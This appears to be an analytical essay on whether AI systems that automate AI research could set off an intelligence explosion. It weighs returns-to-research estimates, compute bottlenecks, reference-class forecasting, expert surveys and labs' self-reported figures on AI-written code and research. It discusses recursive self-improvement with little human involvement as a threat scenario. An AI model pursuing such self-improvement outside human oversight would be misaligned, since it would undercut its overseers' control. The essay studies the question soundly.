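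Bloom's results fall on both sides of the threshold. Transistor numbers doubled about 21 times while semiconductor research doubled just over four times, which gives an *r* of about 5. Bloom and his colleagues put *r* at about 0.32 for the American economy. So the eighteen-fold fall in productivity that critics quote most often comes from a field whose returns were far above the threshold. Even if AI did the research, chips wouldn't necessarily improve explosively, because chipmakers also need factories, and transistor parts are already close to the size of atoms.

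An *r* below 1 would not rule out a period of faster progress. Forethought points out that the world's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive work that AI systems can do is growing more than 500 times faster than that of people. Much of this growth comes from buying more computers, so it doesn't depend on AI improving itself. With an *r* of 0.3, research effort that grows by 5% a year supports technological growth of 1.5% a year, and research effort that grows by 50% a year supports 15%. Such a boom could last only as long as people kept adding computers at that rate, but a critic who relies on a low *r* has to explain why the boom would not happen at all.

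Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, suggest testing for a runaway directly by checking whether the rate of improvement is proportional to capability raised to a power *p* above 1. In the notation above, *p* is 1 + λ − β, so *p* is above 1 exactly when *r* is. They propose to estimate *p* from benchmark scores and claim that the result doesn't depend on how each score is scaled, which can't be true in general because of the problem with logarithmic scales that Walsh raised. Taking the logarithm of a score that doubles every year changes its *p* from 1 to 0, so anyone who uses this test has to justify the scale first.

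### Estimates for software

Erdil and colleagues estimated *r* for five kinds of software. They measured progress by how much less computing a program needs to do the same task as well as before. For four of them, they measured research by the number of people who had published papers on the subject. For the fifth, the chess program Stockfish, they used the number of tests its developers ran each day.

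The table gives their estimates. The last column is simply the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research. SAT solvers are programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, and linear programming is a method for finding the best plan within given limits.

| Field | Years | Central estimate of *r* | 90% interval | Simple ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
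| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | 1.51 |
| Stockfish | 2013–2024 | 0.83 | about 0.6 to 1.1 | 2.4 |

The interval for Stockfish follows from a standard error of 0.15. Four of the five central estimates are above 1, but only the interval for SAT solvers is entirely above 1. The estimate for SAT solvers rests on a very rough measure of progress. Erdil and colleagues took the doubling time from a finding that better algorithms had helped at least as much as better hardware, and assumed that hardware doubled every two years.

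Kirk-Giannini and Davidson use these estimates in *Rebooting the singularity* to argue that strong growth in machine learning is plausible. A reader of their draft pointed out that it gave 1.51 for linear programming, where the central estimate is 1.08, and 0.082 instead of 0.82 for the bottom of one interval. One of the authors agreed that the draft needed correcting, but said he had meant to use the simple ratios throughout because they depend less on the choice of statistical model. He had therefore intended the 1.51, but the draft's 1.58 for reinforcement learning should have been 1.66.

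The preference is hard to defend. A simple ratio is reliable only if research and efficiency have both been growing steadily for long enough. For Stockfish, the field with the best data, the simple ratio is above 1 and almost three times the more careful estimate, which is below 1. The simple ratio is also higher in the other four fields, though sometimes only slightly. If Kirk-Giannini and Davidson used the central estimates instead, four of the five fields would still support their argument, but they would have to admit that linear programming is barely above the threshold.

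A more serious problem is that researchers also gained much more computing power for their experiments, which a count of authors leaves out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that computing power grew three times as fast as the number of researchers, and that a given percentage increase in either helps equally. Three quarters of the progress would be due to computing. An *r* of 1.44 would shrink to 0.36 for researchers alone, and even the 3.54 for SAT solvers would shrink to about 0.9. Erdil and colleagues mention this omission themselves, and it matters a great deal to anyone who expects better software to cause an explosion on a fixed number of computers.

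Taken at face value, the software estimates make it hard to dismiss an intelligence explosion just because ideas get harder to find. A critic has to argue either that *r* is below 1 for AI research in particular or that the estimates attribute too much progress to researchers, which seems easier. Advocates have no comparable estimate among these for language models, the systems people expect to do the research.

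### Whether copies add up

The calculation also assumes that twice as many copies of an AI researcher do twice as much research, which was disputed in the exchange about Ava. The commenter cited OpenAI's own results, in which accuracy rises only linearly as computing power grows exponentially. The commenter also thought that research depends more on the quality of ideas than on their number, so asking five copies of a chatbot would not make the final ideas five times as good.

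An exponent γ can represent the disagreement in the equation, so that effective research grows as *A*^γ instead of *A*. Progress then accelerates only if γ × *r* is above 1. If doubling the copies increases research by 80%, γ is about 0.85 and *r* must be above 1.18. If it increases research by only 50%, γ is about 0.58 and *r* must be above 1.71. SAT solvers are the only field in the table with a central estimate above 1.71.

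However, human researchers also duplicate each other's work, and λ already allows for that. To justify a γ below 1, the critic has to argue that copies would get in each other's way more than people do. Shared blind spots are a good reason to think they would, though the author's point about less and less talented recruits is a reason to doubt it. Nobody has measured γ, and *Rebooting the singularity* sets it at 1 by default, so that paper bears the burden of showing that the losses are small.

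### Computing power as a bottleneck

AI systems that do research need computers to run on and more computers for their experiments. If better software multiplies them but the number of computers stays fixed, the new ones may spend most of their time waiting for results. How much this slows research depends on whether careful thought can reduce the computing they need, for example by helping them choose better experiments or learn more from small ones.

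Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily researchers and computing can replace each other. If σ is above 1, researchers can largely make up for a shortage of computing. If it is below 1, a shortage of either limits how much research gets done. The table shows how much total research would increase if the number of researchers rose and computing stayed the same, assuming both start out equally important.

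| σ | 10 times the researchers | 100 times | 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | just under 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 2,550 |

With a σ of 0.5, research can never double, so an explosion driven by software alone would stall. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out the conditions for an explosion at different values of σ. If σ is above 1, the condition is still that *r* must be above 1. If σ is exactly 1 and the two inputs matter equally, *r* must be above 2. If σ is below 1, an explosion is possible only if ideas get easier to find as technology improves. They consider this implausible, since human researchers could then produce an explosion without AI.

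One estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers, used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages during that time. A company that can easily replace researchers with computing should respond by buying much more computing per employee, and these companies did. The estimate was 2.58, which means that computing and researchers are good substitutes.

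In a second version, they assumed that the companies need experiments on nearly the same scale as their largest models. As the models grew, each such experiment used more computing, and its price rose faster than wages. But the companies spent a larger share of their money on experiments, as expected if researchers could not do without them. This version gave an estimate for σ of −0.10. The true value can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. A σ of 0 would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

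So the same companies and years support opposite conclusions, depending on what counts as an experiment. Neither version is clearly better. If the first were correct, allowing for the size of the largest models should not have changed the estimate, but the estimate changed completely. The second relies more heavily on a guess. Whitfill and Wu had a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumes that the number of large experiments each company could run never changed, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong.

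The first estimate is not very stable either. With data from 2020 onwards it falls to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, so σ could easily be below 1. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing differently, they got 0.89, which is below the threshold of 1, though they describe their results as qualitatively similar in every check.

We can also infer little about an intelligence explosion from the companies' past choices. The companies were adding computers quickly throughout the period, whereas in a software explosion the number of researchers might rise a thousandfold while the number of computers stayed the same. Neither advocates nor critics can therefore treat it as settled whether computing would be a bottleneck. But the burden of proof is heavier for people who predict an explosion through software alone than for people who merely doubt it, because such an explosion needs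 a σ of at least 1.

### Newer models

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers further possible bottlenecks, including shortages of human labour and of the computing power needed to run experiments, run the AI researchers, and train new models. Any of these shortages could weaken the link between better AI and faster improvement of the next system.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) concentrates on human labour. Better technology can let the same computers do more research, or it can reduce the share of research tasks that only people can do. If every task is essential and people must still do a tenth of the work, research can run at most ten times as fast, however efficient the AI becomes. Cutting the human share to 5% raises the limit to twenty times, and cutting it to 1% raises it to a hundred. An advocate who accepts this reasoning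 needs evidence that AI keeps taking over new kinds of task, not just that it is becoming more efficient. The paper's model leaves out the computing needed for experiments, so it does not address Whitfill and Wu's argument.

Another possible bottleneck is checking whether a change has made a system better. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found this difficulty everywhere. Systems that train on their own output improve where their answers can be checked, as in programming and mathematics, and get worse where they can't. The estimates of *r* for software don't reveal this problem, because people judged the results.

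A critic who names a single bottleneck may miss how different parts of the economy reinforce each other. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model several sectors at once. Progress in one makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. Explosive growth depends on whether these effects together outweigh the diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, growth becomes infinite within six years if AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors.

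They find that bottlenecks do not change this result if AI takes over tasks fast enough. A low *r* in one sector, or in the economy of the past, is therefore not enough to refute their model, and a critic has to consider how the sectors interact. But the simulation begins with software research fully automated, and it avoids the bottlenecks only if automation elsewhere is fast. They still need evidence from actual AI systems for both assumptions.

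## Reference classes, past predictions and expert surveys

Models of self-improvement need evidence from actual AI systems, and until recently there was hardly any. Many people have therefore judged how likely a Singularity is by how often similar predictions have come true, which is easier to count.

### Which predictions are similar

*Reference class of the unclassreferenceable* uses what psychologists call the outside view to argue that a Singularity is very unlikely. A user called taw posted it in 2010 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning. People usually expect their projects to go better than they do, and they can often correct for this by taking the outside view, which means ignoring the details and asking how similar projects turned out. The set of similar cases is called a reference class. Taw put belief in a Singularity in the class of beliefs in the coming of a new world,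 good or evil, and said that none of them had ever come true. Taw invited anyone who disagreed to find a reference class that would make a Singularity more likely.

Yudkowsky replied by putting taw's scepticism in the class of beliefs that the future will be just like the past, which he said had never come true either. He called this kind of exchange "reference class tennis". Anyone can respond with a different class, and he thought that picking one out of a hundred amounted to assuming the conclusion.

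Another commenter suggested the class of inventions that changed the basic condition of humanity, such as agriculture, factories and computers. But taw had asked about predictions, and someone pointed out that it is easy to believe in an invention once it exists. A list of successes leaves out everything people expected to change the world that didn't. Taw added that those changes were slow and became large only by adding up, whereas a Singularity is supposed to be sudden.

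A commenter, Larks, accepted that great inventions happen but doubted that they change long-run trends. People flew, built nuclear weapons and ended the Cold War, and the economy went on growing at about 3% a year. Larks said that the Industrial Revolution might be a better counter-example, but that it was hardly one event. Steady growth is a good reason to doubt that any particular invention will speed up the economy, but it doesn't show whether the effect of machines that do research would be more like that of aeroplanes or the Industrial Revolution.

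Laplace's rule, in its general form, shows how much the estimated probability depends on the reference class. After *s* successes in *n* cases, the rule puts the chance of success in the next case at (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The counts in the table are invented, except those in the last row. The final column gives the likelihood ratio needed to bring the claim to even odds.

| Reference class | Successes | Starting probability | Ratio needed |
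|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs in a coming new world | 0 of 1,000 | 0.1% | 1,001 |
| The same beliefs, grouped by tradition | 0 of 20 | 4.5% | 21 |
| Predictions that rely on distant technology | 5 of 100 | 5.9% | 16 |
| Great inventions that might have raised long-run growth | 1 of 30 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Agriculture, factories and computers | 3 of 3 | 80% | none |

The top two rows describe the same history. If a thousand sects took their prophecy from the same few books, they should not be counted as a thousand separate trials, and taw acknowledged that such cases are almost never independent. So even people who accept taw's reference class, and agree that the burden of proof is heavy, can disagree about how heavy it is.

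### When a reference class is defensible

Much of the evidence for the outside view comes from everyday tasks. In one experiment, people who described exactly where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. People who only named a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before.

Yudkowsky argued in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010) that predicting from past cases works for shopping because each year's shopping is like another ball from the same barrel. His test is that the new case should differ from the old ones no more than they differ from each other. Self-improving AI fails this test when it is classed with religious prophecies, because it differs from any of them far more than they differ from each other. He also thought people could justify almost any reference class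 afterwards. If AI improved itself explosively, they would compare it to the origin of life; if the whole economy sped up, as Hanson expects, they would compare that to the invention of farming; and if nothing happened, they would compare the excitement to the apocalypse in the Book of Daniel.

Roko, a commenter on taw's post, explained that reference classes work because things that look alike often have the same hidden causes, and those causes determine what happens. Someone who uses a reference class therefore needs a reason to think that whatever made the earlier cases fail will also affect the new one. Most prophecies of a new world failed because no god or spirit brought it about, which has little to do with whether engineers can automate research.

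Taw had also suggested the class of predictions that rely on technology which doesn't remotely exist yet. This class is much easier to defend, because engineers' predictions often fail because nobody knows what obstacles lie ahead. But a prediction can leave this class as the technology develops. The comparison was fair in 2010 but is less so now that AI systems write programs and suggest research ideas.

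A defensible class must also separate promising ideas from hopeless ones. In 1900 nobody had built a working aeroplane or a perpetual motion machine, so both would have belonged to a class of "things nobody has managed yet". But physicists had strong reasons to think perpetual motion impossible, whereas anyone could see birds flying. The brain is a similar example for human-level AI, but an intelligence explosion has none, since no animal has ever redesigned its own mind. The advocate therefore has a better answer to taw about human-level AI than about an intelligence explosion.

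Yudkowsky accused Hanson of using the outside view to end the discussion. Hanson replied that he had spent far more time than most people on Yudkowsky's arguments about the Singularity. He thought they disagreed about which concepts to trust, and that if Yudkowsky wanted to reason from "intelligence" and "self-improving", he should check how well other people's predictions using those concepts had turned out. That is a reasonable demand, because showing that a critic's reference class is a bad one removes an argument for a low starting probability without giving the advocate any evidence for a high one.

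The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo later proposed that people stop using the phrase "outside view". It originally meant estimating a probability from a reference class, a method with good experimental support. Kokotajlo found that people now also used it for extending a trend, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias, or feeling that a claim sounds like science fiction. He thought the phrase gave these other methods a reputation that only reference classes had earned, and he wanted people to name the method they were using. Yudkowsky predicted that they would call everything "reference class forecasting" instead. Kokotajlo answered that this would at least invite others to ask which class they meant and why it was the best one.

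A commenter who saw less of a problem suggested saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view". This would help here, because both sides have an outside view in the loose sense. Taw's appeal to prophecies and Roodman's appeal to ten thousand years of growth support opposite conclusions.

### Predictions of AI since the 1950s

Predictions of AI are a narrower reference class than beliefs in a new world. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a database of 257 predictions, 95 of which gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint of a range or the year someone had given a 50% chance. If someone had dated only partial AI or superintelligence, he used that date unchanged.

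Experts disagreed widely, often by fifty years or more. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) were that AI would arrive 16 to 25 years later, as were 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts had no visible advantage. They thought this unsurprising, because people become good at judging things when they quickly learn whether they were right, and nobody who predicts human-level AI gets that feedback.

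They also tested the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, so that it might save them from death. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the person's life expectancy, only 12 (22%) fell within five years of that person's expected death. These data therefore don't support the criticism that believers are just afraid of dying.

The study shows that experts' dates deserve little trust, but not that they are wrong. Most of the dates were still in the future in 2012, so Armstrong and Sotala could compare the predictions with each other but not with the outcome. The sample is also narrow. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed the history of AI forecasting for Open Philanthropy, found that 46 of the 65 individual forecasts in a related collection came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and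 the people interviewed by one blogger in 2011 and 2012. The search had started at Yudkowsky's institute, and Muehlhauser suspected that people with other contacts would have found different forecasts.

### How exaggerated the early hype was

Muehlhauser found that excitement about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about "expert systems", programs that copied a specialist's decisions in one narrow field. Critics who count each AI boom as a failed promise of human-level machines are therefore counting too many.

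He also thought people often exaggerate the best-known early predictions. In 1960 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do". But in the same passage Simon expected people to keep an advantage in jobs involving rough surroundings, unusual problems or personal contact. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted another pioneer, Marvin Minsky, as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article contained other errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald Turing".

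Some of the predictions did fail, however, including Good's, which bear directly on the Singularity. In 1962 he guessed that machines would cause an explosive development in science by 1978. By 1970 he had moved the date of the first ultraintelligent machine to about 1994, give or take ten years.

Most researchers were more careful than Good. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42% expected them to take more than 50 years. The first two groups, together a majority, were too optimistic, but the largest single group was right.

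The early critics had a mixed record too. The librarian Mortimer Taube argued in 1961 that a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel made machine intelligence impossible. Muehlhauser finds this unpersuasive because Taube never explains why the theorem would not also rule out intelligent brains. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus did much better in 1965, and Muehlhauser considers his criticisms largely correct and impressive in hindsight. Dreyfus met his dialectical burden by explaining why the methods of the time would not work, but AI researchers hardly answered him and so did not meet theirs. Muehlhauser calls his review a short study, and Karnofsky notes in *AI Timelines* that Open Philanthropy did not have outside experts check it.

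### How much past failure should count

If experts are equally likely to say "in about twenty years" whether AI is twenty years away or a hundred, their prediction has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's mind. Such predictions would count against AI only if experts made them more often when AI is far away than when it is near, and nobody has shown that they do. A bad record therefore means that experts' confidence isn't evidence for AI, but it doesn't make AI less likely.

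The years without success lower the probability of AI, but only slightly, as Davidson's calculation based on years of effort showed. Anyone who lowers the probability for those years and again because the predictions failed is largely counting the same fact twice.

Past failures raise the burden for an advocate who offers only authority or a feeling that AI is close. Armstrong and Sotala found a surprising number of such predictions. Others argued that AI would arrive when computers matched the brain's speed, without showing that no new ideas were needed. An advocate who makes that argument today should expect the same objection. Someone who offers a measured trend and says what would refute it is in a different position from Good in 1962.

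### What experts expect now

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asking when there will be a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, reports the answers from 2023, which assume that science continues without disruption. The newest results come from December 2024 but appeared in September 2026, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a news report from the Hungarian outlet Portfolio.

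The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of experts and superforecasters (people who have done unusually well in forecasting tournaments). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's latest answers on AGI.

| Who answered | When | What they had to date | Median year | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2016 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2061 | 45 |
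| AI researchers | 2022 | The same | 2059 | 37 |
| AI researchers | 2023 | The same | 2047 | 24 |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | The same | 2042 | 18 |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Every occupation can be automated | 2098 | 74 |
| Panel of experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 | 24 |
| Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2047 | 21 |

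Several of these answers lie in the familiar range of 16 to 25 years, but the predicted date has moved 19 years earlier since 2016. If researchers always said "twenty years", it would have moved a year later every year. Good's date, by contrast, had moved later.

The rows for December 2024 show how much the answers depend on the wording. An occupation is made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task by 2042, it is hard to see why some occupations should not be automatable until 2098. AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large. An advocate who quotes only 2042, or a critic who quotes only 2098, is choosing the convenient answer.

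The sample also has limits. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies, and analysed 1,580 of them. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because they now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its list. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys in general may attract people who are optimistic about the field. It also warns that it is difficult to tell how far to trust experts on AGI, because none of them can have a track record on it.

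The panel's definition counts a commercial system as AGI only if it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The median year of 2050 is conditional on that agreement, as are the panel's 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives unconditional chances of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. These are approximate because the median answers to two questions may come from different people.

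Strictly speaking, the experts were predicting what their own panel, called LEAP, would say. The institute once asked what share of the panel would choose a certain description of AI in 2030, and reported the average answer, 23%, as if it were the probability of that outcome. But panelists could all be certain that 23% of the panel would choose a description without thinking it had a 23% chance of being right. The institute changed the wording after critics objected, and the post *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* discusses the mistake.

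### Experts who were too cautious

Recent forecasts have often underestimated AI progress. In late 2025 the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The institute had found the same in an earlier study of three other tests.

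The 33% was only five problems out of fifteen, though. According to a note under the results, the best earlier models had solved one problem each, but three different problems between them. The forecast was still much too low, but the test is too small to show by how much.

We also can't tell from short-term results who is right about AGI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with people who expected it later. Both groups predicted the year's progress about equally well. They disagree about what high test scores will lead to, so a year of high scores does little to settle their disagreement. The experts' mistakes are a reason to distrust anyone who cites their 2050 estimate as proof that AGI is far away, but they aren't evidence for any particular earlier date.

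### Forecasts of an intelligence explosion

AGI forecasts are little evidence of what happens after AGI arrives. If returns to research are low, AGI might not cause an intelligence explosion. The explosion could also begin before AGI, because a system could automate AI research without outperforming lawyers and accountants, as some definitions of AGI require. But 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that a system could meet the definition used on Metaculus, a forecasting website, without being able to help automate research.

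Researchers have sometimes asked about later developments more directly. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked experts when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, and the median answer was around 2040 to 2050. They also asked about superintelligence and how fast these changes would come. The Forecasting Research Institute designed its late-2025 questions with a possible explosion in mind, but the results it highlighted were about test scores, hiring, company valuations and data centres, and don't give the probability of an explosion.

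The news site Cybernews asked the most direct question in its survey of 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian report on the survey, describes recursive self-improvement as a system helping to create a better version of itself, which can then continue the process with little human involvement. About 26% of the researchers said this already existed, 21% expected it within two years, 35% expected it in three to 25 years, and 3% said it would never happen. Even if the 103 were a random sample, the true share who think it already exists could be anywhere from about 18% to 35%.

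Only 6% of the same researchers thought that superintelligence already existed, so at least a fifth believed that self-improvement had begun without producing superintelligence. Many researchers evidently use the term "self-improvement" for something much milder than Good's explosion, so an advocate can't cite the 26% as support for such an explosion.

A question about AI's overall importance comes closer to the broad meaning of a Singularity. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts how AI would rank among technologies by 2040. On average they gave a 35% chance that it would be comparable to electricity, 24% to agriculture, and 11% to the rise of humans. The last two add up to a 35% chance of a change at least as great as agriculture. Their answers about AGI imply only about a 20% chance by 2039, so some of them seem to expect an enormous transformation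 without AGI as the panel defines it. However, the institute did not ask in this question whether progress would keep accelerating.

Surveys matter more when the question is whether to take precautions. In AI Impacts' latest survey, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% in 2023. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the researchers wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. Even if 10% is ten times too high, a 1% chance could still meet the practical burden of proof for many precautions.

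## What AI systems and laboratories have shown so far

For sixty years, people argued about machines that do AI research without having any to observe. In 2025 and 2026, AI companies gave AI systems a growing share of their own research and began to publish figures about it. Both sides of the argument cite these figures, often the same ones. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, notes that some observers see the use of AI in AI research as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as a mundane extension of researchers' existing software tools.

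A fact that both sides expected has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it should hardly change anyone's mind. AI companies' heavy use of AI is one such fact. It matters much more whether their systems now improve faster than they would have with extra people and money alone.

### Two measures of progress

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks these systems can complete. A system has a time horizon of two hours if it succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that the longest horizon doubled every 89 days in the data since 2024, but about every 196 days in the full series, which starts in 2019. The horizon grows about 17-fold in a year at the faster rate and less than fourfold at the slower one.

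Going from 16 hours to a working month of about 167 hours takes 3.4 doublings, which is ten months at the faster rate and 22 at the slower one. An advocate who uses the faster rate should explain why the period since 2024 is the better guide. METR can't yet say which rate still holds, because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Even a system with a long horizon succeeds only half the time at tasks of that length, and these are tasks that somebody has already defined.

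Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score started rising faster after April 2024, and for more than two years since then it has risen steadily by about 14 to 15 points a year. Hyperbolic growth would have kept speeding up, at least on the right scale. The choice of scale is a problem here too, because a steady gain in points corresponds to exponential growth in the computing behind the systems.

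### What money and computing power explain

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives figures for checking how much of this rise needs a special explanation. A company gains about 4.5 points on Epoch's index by doubling either the computing power used to train a model or the efficiency with which its software uses that power. Training computing power has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and a 2024 estimate put the growth in software efficiency at about threefold a year. Multiplied together, these rates give a 12- to 15-fold increase a year, equivalent to 16 to 18 points.

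That is slightly more than the index has gained. The software estimate also comes from before AI systems did much research. A company that kept buying computers and hiring people at the old rate would therefore have made about as much progress as we have seen, even if AI had contributed nothing to the research. More than half of the gain would have come from larger training runs.

Staff at the leading AI companies also grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and the world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. In a self-sustaining acceleration, progress speeds up even when the number of researchers, the amount of training compute and other outside inputs stay constant. Nobody has been able to observe this, because none of these inputs has stayed constant.

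An advocate can reply that the money is part of the feedback, since better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips. This is already happening at individual companies, but so far investors have provided much of the money in the hope of later returns. Local opposition can also slow the growth. It led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

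### Who has to explain a break in the trend

In an online argument about when AGI will arrive, one participant said that the burden of proof lies more with the person who expects a trend to break, as it would have with someone who doubted Moore's law in 1995, but added that it isn't completely clear where the burden should lie. The other replied that physics sets an end to Moore's law, and even a rough date for it.

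The sceptical participant asked what evidence had led some people to give more than even odds to AGI arriving within ten years. The sceptic argued that a decade earlier almost any sensible forecast would have been spread over many decades, so these people must have seen something that ruled out most of the later dates. The sceptic gave the example of someone who put an 80% chance on AGI being more than 15 years away, and five years later put a 50% chance on its arriving within ten.

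Both forecasts are for the same date. The probability that AGI would come before then rose from 20% to 50%, or from odds of 1:4 to 1:1. The evidence needed for that change isn't a heavy burden: a likelihood ratio of 4, or slightly more because five years had passed without AGI. The sceptic's own estimate for the next five or ten years had risen from below 2% to about 5%, a ratio of at least 2.6. Someone who moved from 2% to 50% would need a ratio of 49, so much of the dispute is about people's starting estimates.

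The believer's main evidence was that AI agents can already do almost all human mental work, weighted by the time people spend on it, or are only a few doublings of METR's time horizon away. The sceptic asked why this means anyone is close to the ideas needed to automate scientific discovery. The sceptic expected automating research to produce a speedup of perhaps 1.5 to 2 times, because the important parts would stay hard.

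Because METR's horizon has grown for years, anyone who says it will stop growing next month owes a reason. But the trend supports only a forecast of the quantity METR measures. An advocate who goes on to predict machines that make scientific discoveries on their own has to defend that step separately. Nordmann demanded the same of people who went from faster spelling to transmitting thoughts.

### How much of the research AI does

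Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how its staff first wrote all their code by hand, then copied short pieces from chatbots, and then began using agents that could write and edit whole files. The table gives the most cited figures, all self-reported. Most appear in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* or in Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*. Willison (2026) describes the chart of OpenAI's spending.

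| What was measured | Earlier | Later | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of approved code written by AI | low single digits, January 2025 | over 80%, May 2026 | Anthropic |
| Share of AI research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision | 1%, March 2026 | 26%, August 2026 | Anthropic |
| How often Claude made better research decisions than people | 50%, models of 2025 | 64%, April 2026 | Anthropic |
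| How many times more productive AI makes its users | no figure | about 4 | Anthropic's staff |
| The same | no figure | 1.4 to 2 | Technical workers surveyed by METR |
| Daily spending on AI by the median researcher | near $0, February 2026 | about $600, late August 2026 | OpenAI |

Anthropic says that Claude "leads" 26% of the work, a figure based on ratings by the company's own models. It also says that it has found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress attributable to AI. The two findings are compatible, because even if Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, AI would have to do half of the work instantly.

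The share of code is even less informative about pace, because writing code is only part of research. Spending reflects what a company believes its AI is worth and doesn't measure how much the AI discovers. Willison suspects that the sharp rise in OpenAI's spending from late July came when its staff got access to the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Spending this much suggests that the assistants are of some use, but rising use alone can't show how much they help, because people overestimate new tools.

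These figures still count against Walsh's objection that getting better at a task doesn't help AI improve itself, because AI systems now do a substantial part of the work of building their successors. A critic who doubts that machines will ever do AI research has to say which parts they won't do and why.

### Tests by outsiders

People outside the companies have found clearer limits. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. This is a better test than a survey because the judges knew the questions well and didn't rely on anyone's impression of their own productivity.

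But two cases are very few. Agents that produced acceptable work half the time would still fail both cases in a quarter of such tests. Chan and colleagues also mention an automated system that came up with research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. Workshops usually set a lower standard than the conference itself. They also note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

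In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the writer Ramez Naam interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as showing little or no improvement. If he is right, OpenAI's researchers are using far more AI even though it hasn't become much better at these tasks. That could happen if they have plenty of easy work to give it.

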